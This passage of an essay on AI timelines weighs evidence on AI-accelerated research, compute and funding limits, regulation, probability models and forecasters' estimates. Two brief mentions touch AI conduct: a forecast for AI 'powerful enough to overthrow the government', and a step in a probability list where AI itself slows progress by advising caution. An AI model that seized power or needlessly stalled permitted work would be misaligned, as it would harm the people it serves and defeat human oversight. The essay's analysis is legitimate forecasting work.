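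In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which the human authors had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and authors may be hard to please about their own subject. Even so, as in Epoch AI's test, the agents could build and run experiments, but their research was not good enough.

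These results are hard to reconcile with AI making researchers ten times as productive. If AI doesn't help with a fifth of a researcher's work, it can make that person at most five times as productive, however much it speeds up the rest. A tenfold boost requires the unaided part to be less than a tenth. Researchers could partly get around this limit by choosing projects that suit AI, such as running a hundred cheap experiments where they would once have thought hard about one. Anthropic's staff also had stronger models by October than the two that failed Epoch AI's test. Still, Tadepalli's account fits these tests better than Cotra's does, because a threefold boost is possible even if up to a third of the work gets no help from AI.

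McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Until it can, copying the software won't multiply the research workforce to the same degree, because the people who supply the missing part become the bottleneck. The change could be abrupt, because raising the automated share of the work from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

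### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In September, before METR published its study, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A loop sustains itself when each gain leads to a further gain at least as large. If today's feedback is a fifth as strong as it needs to be, then in the simplest case an initial gain of 10 points leads to 2 more, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. If it is a tenth as strong, the total is about 11. AI would be useful to its developers in either case, but progress would still depend on people, chips and money from outside the loop.

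One reply is that the feedback may strengthen. Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves, so a shortfall of 5 to 10 times may not last long. METR's results partly support this reply, since few people had expected so large an effect. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the study came out.

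METR also found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A doubled pace doesn't by itself refute Naam, because a self-sustaining loop requires the pace to keep rising, and a company's pace could double and then level off.

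The subtitle of Cotra's article gives the "naive extrapolation" as superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Some simple arithmetic shows both where such a date can come from and how fragile it is. Suppose that Anthropic used to need 24 months for a certain amount of progress, and that since October 2025 the same amount has taken 12. If the time halves again with every further step of that size, the next steps take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole infinite series ends in October 2027. In general, if each step is *s* times as fast as the last, the series ends 24 / (*s* − 1) months after October 2025:

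| Speed-up per step (*s*) | End of the series |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | June 2032 |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | October 2030 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | October 2027 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | October 2026 |

The last date has already passed without infinite progress, so a speed-up of three times can't have been the start of such a series. More importantly, METR measured one speed-up, and the calculation depends on whether the next will be as large. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, each further two years' worth of progress will take 12 months, and the series will never end.

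Measurements over the next year could separate these cases. Ideas get harder to find, so if the pace in October 2027 is still about twice the old rate, AI's growing help and any extra chips will have roughly kept up with the rising difficulty. If the pace is four times the old rate, on work that isn't easy to check and without a matching rise in research compute, that would be strong evidence that the loop has begun to sustain itself.

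## Limits of chips, power, money and political permission

Unless AI research can sustain itself, progress depends on what AI companies can buy. Since 2020, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continued, training runs at the end of 2049 would use about 10^16 times as much computation as today's. Even if chips kept improving at their recent pace, each run would cost about a trillion times as much as it does now. Growth therefore has to slow well before 2050.

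Epoch AI updated its figures on 5 November:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading models | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |

Training computation grows roughly 5.2-fold a year because spending grows 3.5-fold and the computation each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2). Most of the growth therefore comes from spending more money. If spending stayed flat, training computation would eventually grow by only about 50% a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms also make the same amount of computation about 3.5 times as effective each year.

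### When the money runs short

For a few years, the leading companies can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If each year their computing power quadruples and the world total triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

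The industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Without room to gain share, fourfold growth would require companies to more than double that spending every year. Even if spending grew 70% a year, the recent pace of the largest cloud companies, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in just over four years and all of it in about nine. AI would have to speed up the whole economy to pay for that growth.

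In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) projects that the largest AI training systems will grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, when one will cost around $140 billion. A 2030 system on the same trend would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then. If budgets stop growing, further growth will have to come from cheaper chips. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, and at Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49 it would take 19. One commenter expected chip factories to keep expanding, which would raise total growth to 1.56-fold a year and shorten the wait to 17 years. Under these estimates, the increase would be complete in 2045 at the earliest.

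### Chips, power and data

Larger expansions of computing power also take longer. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Investors who want to see a return before they commit more money therefore have to wait longer each time, and these waits would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

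This slowdown hasn't shown up yet. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's computing budget would grow 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Builders can also beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists the bottlenecks from the agency's November outlook: grid connections, advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment. The IEA expects these shortages to last for years and lowered its projection because of them. In Denmark,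 Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can support at peak demand, and the agency says some will never be built.

The world has enough electricity. It generated 32,402 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), so using 1,000 terawatt-hours for AI would take about 3%. Getting power to the right places is harder, because transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as power plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Even so, the combined capacity of the 93 purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, and would reach about 50 gigawatts if companies finish them. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that demand could exceed the agency's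 projections after 2030 if investment clears the bottlenecks. These shortages seem more likely to slow AI's growth than to stop it.

Developers may run out of text before they run out of power. Nesov calculates that a model trained on the 2028 system would ideally learn from 1,400 trillion tokens, while developers might have 100 trillion that they could repeat 14 times. In earlier experiments, the first five or so repetitions were nearly as useful as new text, but later ones helped less. Reinforcement learning makes the shortage less serious because the model learns from its own attempts.

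Companies have also been training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach nine months, because beyond that length it makes more sense to wait for better chips and algorithms.

### What slower growth does to a timeline

Most of these estimates put the slowdown between 2027 and 2030. AI progress would slow a little later, since companies need time to make full use of the hardware they already have. One commenter on Nesov's post expected growth in computing power to slow greatly by 2029, but thought AI progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

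A forecaster can turn this into a yearly chance of arrival, meaning the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of being enough, given that everything before it was not. (In the earlier log-uniform example, this chance rose with each failure.) If effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, then

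yearly chance = 1 − 0.9^*g*

Fivefold growth in training computation and 3.5-fold gains from algorithms make *g* about 1.24. That is on the high side, since Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's report found 10.7-fold growth in effective compute, or about 1.03. With 1.24, the yearly chance is 12%, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 41%. What happens after that depends on which inputs slow down:

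| From 2031 | *g* | Yearly chance | Before 2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 1.24 | 12% | 95% | 5% |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 0.71 | 7% | 86% | 14% |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to computing power | 0.30 | 3% | 67% | 33% |

The 10% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. In the bottom row, the forecaster gives a 41% chance that superintelligence arrives in the next four years, 26% to the nineteen years after that, and 33% to 2050 or later. This person could sound like an optimist or a sceptic, depending on whether someone heard only the first number or only the last. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, their estimate of the chance that it arrives before 2050 falls from 67% to 45%.

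The further away a milestone is, the more a slowdown delays it. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, to predict when AI would complete month-long software tasks. The slowdown moved the date from 2029 to 2033 for 50% reliability, and delayed it by seven years for 80% reliability, which takes longer to reach. Superintelligence is presumably further off than either, so more of the progress towards it would happen at the slower pace.

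### Whether better algorithms can replace more chips

The gap between the last two rows of the table comes down to whether algorithms can keep improving without ever more computing power. Whitfill and colleagues assume they can't. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so after a short adjustment

growth rate of algorithms = (λ / β) × growth rate of computing power for experiments

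Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If growth in computing power halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. This result supports their account of what more training does, but it doesn't show whether researchers need more experiments to find better algorithms, which the forecast also depends on.

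Progress since then has been faster than even their scenario without a slowdown. METR's best result is now 27 hours, 2.6 doublings short of a working month. AI would reach that length in autumn 2027 at the recent pace, or in mid-2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. METR also ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Progress can evidently speed up without faster growth in training computation, although Anthropic may have been buying more chips for experiments.

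An appendix to the paper adds research labour to the model. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, and that growth in computing power for experiments slows from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year. To keep algorithms improving at the old rate, labour that used to double every year would have to grow almost sixfold a year. Companies can't hire that fast, but they could run more copies of an AI researcher if AI could do the whole job. Those copies would compete with the experiments for chips.

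It therefore matters a great deal whether AI can automate research before growth in investment slows. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that investment and research effort can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI can sustain its own progress by then or progress slows. This slightly oversimplifies, because AI could still automate research in 2035 after a few years of slower growth. But a company that automates research while its budget is still growing will have far more chips for each new idea.

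### Governments and companies that choose to wait

On 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress were considering three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

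For this forecast, limits on growth matter much more than limits on release, because an unreleased superintelligence would still exist. A ban on release could still delay superintelligence by cutting the revenue that pays for the next model.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. These measures could make a later pause easier to enforce, but none would by itself stop a training run.

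AI companies could also stop on their own. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that some staff think training should stop, while others think the problems can be fixed. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That wouldn't delay superintelligence, though it could keep outsiders from learning that it had arrived. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. A company that does so delays superintelligence only if its rivals are well behind or do the same.

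In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 15% chance that, if the United States decided today that it wanted an AI pause and approached China, the talks would produce a well-designed one that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. The chance of such a pause happening soon is lower, since the US government would first have to want it. A badly designed pause could still delay superintelligent AI.

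How long a pause lasts matters more for 2050 than whether one happens. If all progress stopped from 2028 through 2032 and then resumed where it left off, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 in the table's bottom row would fall from 41% to 12%, but the chance before 2050 would fall only from 67% to 62%. A ban that lasted until 2050 would cut the chance before 2050 to 12%.

### War, and a product of ten probabilities

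This year's disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was the largest energy supply shock in history, according to the IEA. It did not stop electricity use from growing. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecast a 3.6% rise for the year, partly because of data centres. An invasion of Taiwan would be much worse for AI, because most of the world's advanced AI chips come from there.

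Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, included war and other disruptions in a list of ten things that must go right. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have succeeded:

| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
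| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five disruptions alone would leave a 38% chance, so most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps. The lowest figure, 16%, depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough.

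The target is also much more demanding than superintelligence in one respect, because the AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that an expensive superhuman AGI wouldn't count. Without the steps on cost, robots and mass production, their figures give a probability of about 9%, although a superintelligence might need better algorithms than they had in mind.

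Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each probability takes the earlier successes into account, but this is hard to do because the steps often have a common cause. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success. If they are independent, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. But suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and each step has a 95% chance if it is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but all ten now succeed 30% of the time, because each success makes it more likely that AGI is easy to build. A forecaster who accounted for this would give the first step 60%, then, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, 80% for the second, 90% for the third and close to 95% for the later ones.

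Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and said they had adjusted their numbers, for example by assuming that factories would expand much faster in a world on course for AGI. They also pointed out that some links between steps lower the combined probability, since governments are more likely to regulate, and rivals more likely to start a war, when AGI looks close. But it is hard to imagine a world in which nine difficult things have already gone right, and small errors compound. Raising each of the ten probabilities by a quarter of its value, capped at 100%, would raise the result about sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.5%.

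The first two steps look much more likely now than they did in 2023. A forecaster who still uses the list should also raise the probabilities of the later steps, because whatever made the first two easier than expected may make the rest easier too.

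## Forecasts by explicit models and by individual forecasters

The ten-step list by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders requires separate judgements about algorithms, robots, factories and wars, but a forecaster can also estimate when AGI will arrive while knowing almost nothing about AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI became a field. Once a year this person hears how much effort went into AI and whether anybody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by a given date.

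### Seventy years without AGI

In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial that might have produced AGI. The forecaster chooses a chance of success for the first year, 1/*m*, and lowers it after every failure, so that after *n* failed years the chance for the next one is 1/(*m* + *n*). The chance of failing in all of the next *k* years is a product in which neighbouring terms cancel, leaving (*m* + *n* − 1) / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1). Therefore

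chance of AGI within *k* years = *k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years, and 23 remain before 2050:

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance of AGI before 2050 | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3095 |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 2395 |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 2195 |
| 1 in 50 | 16% | 2145 |
| 1 in 2 | 24% | 2097 |

The last row uses Laplace's rule, which Davidson rejects because it implies that the founders of the field had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. He favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on how often other ambitious technologies have succeeded, and thinks anything above 1 in 50 is hard to justify.

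With *m* at 300, seventy years of failure reduce the chance of AGI within 23 years only slightly, from 7% in 1956 to 6% now. Someone who puts the chance much below 6% can't base that mainly on the field's failures, and must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

A calendar year is a poor unit because far more research took place in 2026 than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems. Both inputs have been growing quickly, so the coming years contain more trials than the same number of past years. If there had been 70 trials so far and there were 70 more before 2050, a first-trial chance of 1 in 300 would give a 16% chance by then instead of 6%. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when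 he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted computation. He combined these estimates, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson's report has a good answer, which is that the trials are only a convenient way to produce a distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, and the forecaster can judge that distribution directly. In the yearly version, *m* is roughly the number of years within which someone in 1956 should have given AGI an even chance of arriving.

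A more serious problem is that the person in isolation has never heard of the transformer or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be combined with other evidence. To raise the probability from 6% to 80%, that evidence must be about 64 times as likely if AGI arrives before 2050 as if it doesn't. Starting from 16%, a factor of 21 is enough. The events of 2026 could plausibly be evidence of that strength, but nobody knows how likely a year like this one would be if AGI were a century away.

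### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on the evidence that Davidson left out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model of how AI takes over research at a leading AI company.

The model begins with coding. The original version extends METR's time horizon until the horizon is long enough for AI to replace all the company's programmers. Progress depends on how fast the company adds chips and staff, and on how much AI already helps the staff.

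The next stage is automating research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment more useful. When AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher and no longer needs people to do its research.

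After that, the model estimates how quickly AI improves itself. The outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings in December 2025, taste alone did not improve fast enough, so each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings got shorter. More chips could also keep progress going, so he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years and a 30% chance that it would follow within one.

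A computer runs the model many times, drawing each setting from a range the forecaster has chosen. Some of the ranges come from data, but the group says the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. In December Lifland moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo added a year to his.

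### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The group's single most likely year was 2027, but its median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's.

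The group has since revised its forecasts several times, and has changed the milestone it emphasises:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coding | 2030 | Mid-2032 | A new model |
| Early 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data |
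| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Little change |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The superhuman coder target of 2025 was slightly harder than automated coding, and a Superhuman AI Researcher comes later than either. Lifland's move from 2030 to 2027 in November is therefore larger than a comparison with his earlier coding forecasts would suggest.

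The delay in December 2025 came mainly from remodelling. With Lifland's median settings, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
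| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| Updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |

Only about seven months of this clearly came from a new measurement of METR's 80% horizon, which had grown more slowly than expected. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes in the old model. It had implicitly assumed that ideas never get harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much partly automated research would speed up progress.

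The next revision moved the forecast earlier, mostly because of data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in METR's time horizon and results from new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgment that METR's data can't confirm. At one doubling every four months, lowering the requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift.

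By August the group was uneasy about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding. Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so automated coding would arrive in May 2028.

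The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of an earlier METR study, as roughly the lowest believable value, and the same calculation starting from it gives spring 2030. He also forecast from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and took some confidence from getting nearly the same date with all three methods. But he chose the settings for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The group says it may have leaned unconsciously towards numbers that confirmed its views.

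The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of the group's forecasters had assumed this and others hadn't thought much about it, so part of the difference between the old and new dates may come from a change in the question.

### The November update

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI had raised the pace of AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

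The two biggest corrections of December 2025 had reduced the effect of early help from AI, the part of the model that METR's findings now contradict. The corrections were still right, because research does get harder and the bug was a real error. But the old model's errors had partly cancelled out its underestimate of something else, which the group has not confidently identified.

With the model in doubt, Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods:

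| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to software research from each point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
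| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the least trust. If a model gives some observation less than a 4% chance, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 simulations will match it, and those will have the most extreme settings. These settings may be correct, but a result this surprising is also a sign that the model has the wrong structure, in which case the matching simulations are no more reliable than the discarded ones. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date became later, because progress between May and November then looked less abrupt.

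The other methods avoid this problem, but they all depend on what has happened inside Anthropic, so they will all be wrong if the company's recent pace was unusual. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If 80% of that smaller increase were due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3 times, which is much closer to the model's forecast.

All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. Their estimates of the probability that AI will match top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

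### Criticism of the model's structure

In 2025 the writer Titotal published a detailed critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. One of its main objections was to the assumption that time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi was impressed by the critique's quality.

A forecast from such a curve hardly depends on how capable AI is now. The horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether today's AI can do one-minute tasks or one-month tasks. The date depends almost entirely on how long the next doubling takes and the rate at which later doublings shorten, and nobody has measured that rate.

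The group defends the curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length. That is a fair argument about the curve's eventual shape, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun. In December 2025, replacing the curve with a plain exponential moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the plain exponential gave 2030. The recent data therefore made the dispute less important, but using them meant relying on a trend that was about two years old.

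If Naam is right that AI performance on real work is falling further behind performance on METR's tasks, the model's dates are too early whatever curve it uses. The move to coding uplift partly addresses his objection, since uplift concerns real work. But the estimates of uplift come largely from employees' self-reports.

The model is also much less informative about 2050 than about 2030. Its makers use the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend covers about seven years, so this rule supports forecasts into the early 2030s. The simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but the group admits that they become more likely to seriously mismatch reality the further they go.

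The late tails of its forecasts therefore come mostly from judgement. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Lifland gave a 10% chance that even coding would not be fully automated until after 2085. They had built the same model and their medians were less than three years apart, but they disagreed considerably about how long AI could take if it didn't come soon.

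### Where individual forecasters differ

Other forecasters have reacted to the same evidence without adopting the group's dates. They also forecast different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
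| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year of November 2026, if nobody slows down |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Scott Alexander | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil debated in November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and that both considered the gap fairly small. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

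Erdil's numbers make sense if AI can become very useful without setting off a compounding speed-up in AI research. Useful AI would then spread through the economy as companies add chips, data and robots, and full automation would take until about 2040. Kokotajlo thinks the speed-up METR found will probably compound. The crucial question is whether a doubled pace would lead to further doublings or happen only once.

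Mowshowitz also accepts that progress has accelerated, but he expects less from AI in 2027 than Kokotajlo does. He writes in thezvi that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility. One of his reasons is that in an exponential process, a small error in the rate of acceleration leads to a large error in the date. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, if AI developers went ahead at full speed and had nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. His forecast therefore differs from the AI Futures Project's by perhaps a year.

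Christiano's forecast has received particular attention because he had published little in recent years. He co-invented the method of training AI on human feedback that helped make ChatGPT possible, and until this year he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He has since joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Patel (2026) reports his one-in-three estimate in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano describes the milestone as AI "much better than humans at almost everything", in passages reproduced by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This is close to the usual definition of superintelligence.

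Christiano's milestone is harder to reach than the AI Futures Project's top-expert level, and his one-year window is slightly shorter than the period to the end of 2027. His estimate of one in three and the group's 35–65% may therefore reflect much the same view of the technology.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he expects AI to start automating AI research in the way it has already automated mathematics. His forecast depends heavily on that comparison. Unlike a proof, an idea for training a better model gets a score only after an expensive experiment, and the score may not measure what the developers care about. If this difference is minor, Christiano's number deserves to be taken seriously, but if it explains why agents still failed this year's tests of open-ended research, a lower number is more reasonable.

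### Ord's case for a wide range

Toby Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates. He cares more about the width of his forecast than its median. Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2028 would never start a project that takes eight years to produce results, even if it would be extremely valuable if AI arrived in 2040.

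Disagreement between well-informed people supports him. Kokotajlo and Erdil know each other's arguments and have seen the same public evidence. An outsider who can't tell which of them is right could weight their forecasts equally, which would put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 35%. The outsider's distribution would also be wider than a typical forecaster's, because it would cover one's early dates and the other's late dates.

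The AI Futures Project's history of revisions is another reason to keep a wide range. In less than a year, Lifland's median for automated coding moved earlier by two years, and his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher then moved earlier by about three years in under three months. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but anyone whose median moves this much in a few months should expect it to move again, in a direction they can't predict.

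Kokotajlo could reply that a wide range doesn't justify ignoring good evidence, and that METR's study was good evidence. Ord's argument doesn't show that the early dates are wrong. A forecaster can give a high chance to 2027 or 2028 and still include a long tail of later dates, as Kokotajlo did earlier this year.

Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI, meaning AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, will arrive by 2027. His figures for 2034 and 2045 imply a chance of about 6% in each later year if it hasn't already arrived. Continuing at that rate through 2049 gives a total of about 80%, so even Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, leaves about a one-in-five chance that AGI will not arrive before 2050. The chance that superintelligence will not arrive by then must be at least slightly higher, because it requires more.

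His 80% differs from the 94% implied by Kokotajlo's December forecast because the two forecasters disagree about how quickly the remaining problems would be solved if the current approach stalled. METR's study provides little evidence on that, since it measured an approach that hadn't stalled.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with all of these forecasters about what kind of event to expect. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to unfold over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Electric motors did little for factories for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and reorganized the work.

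Like a ban on release, slow adoption would delay superintelligence only indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for the next model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question how far AI's abilities can go. Some skills require experience of the real world, and developers can't gather it as fast as they like when mistakes can have serious consequences. Self-driving car companies, for example, had to build up experience on the road over many years. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting elections, where chance limits accuracy however intelligent the forecaster is.

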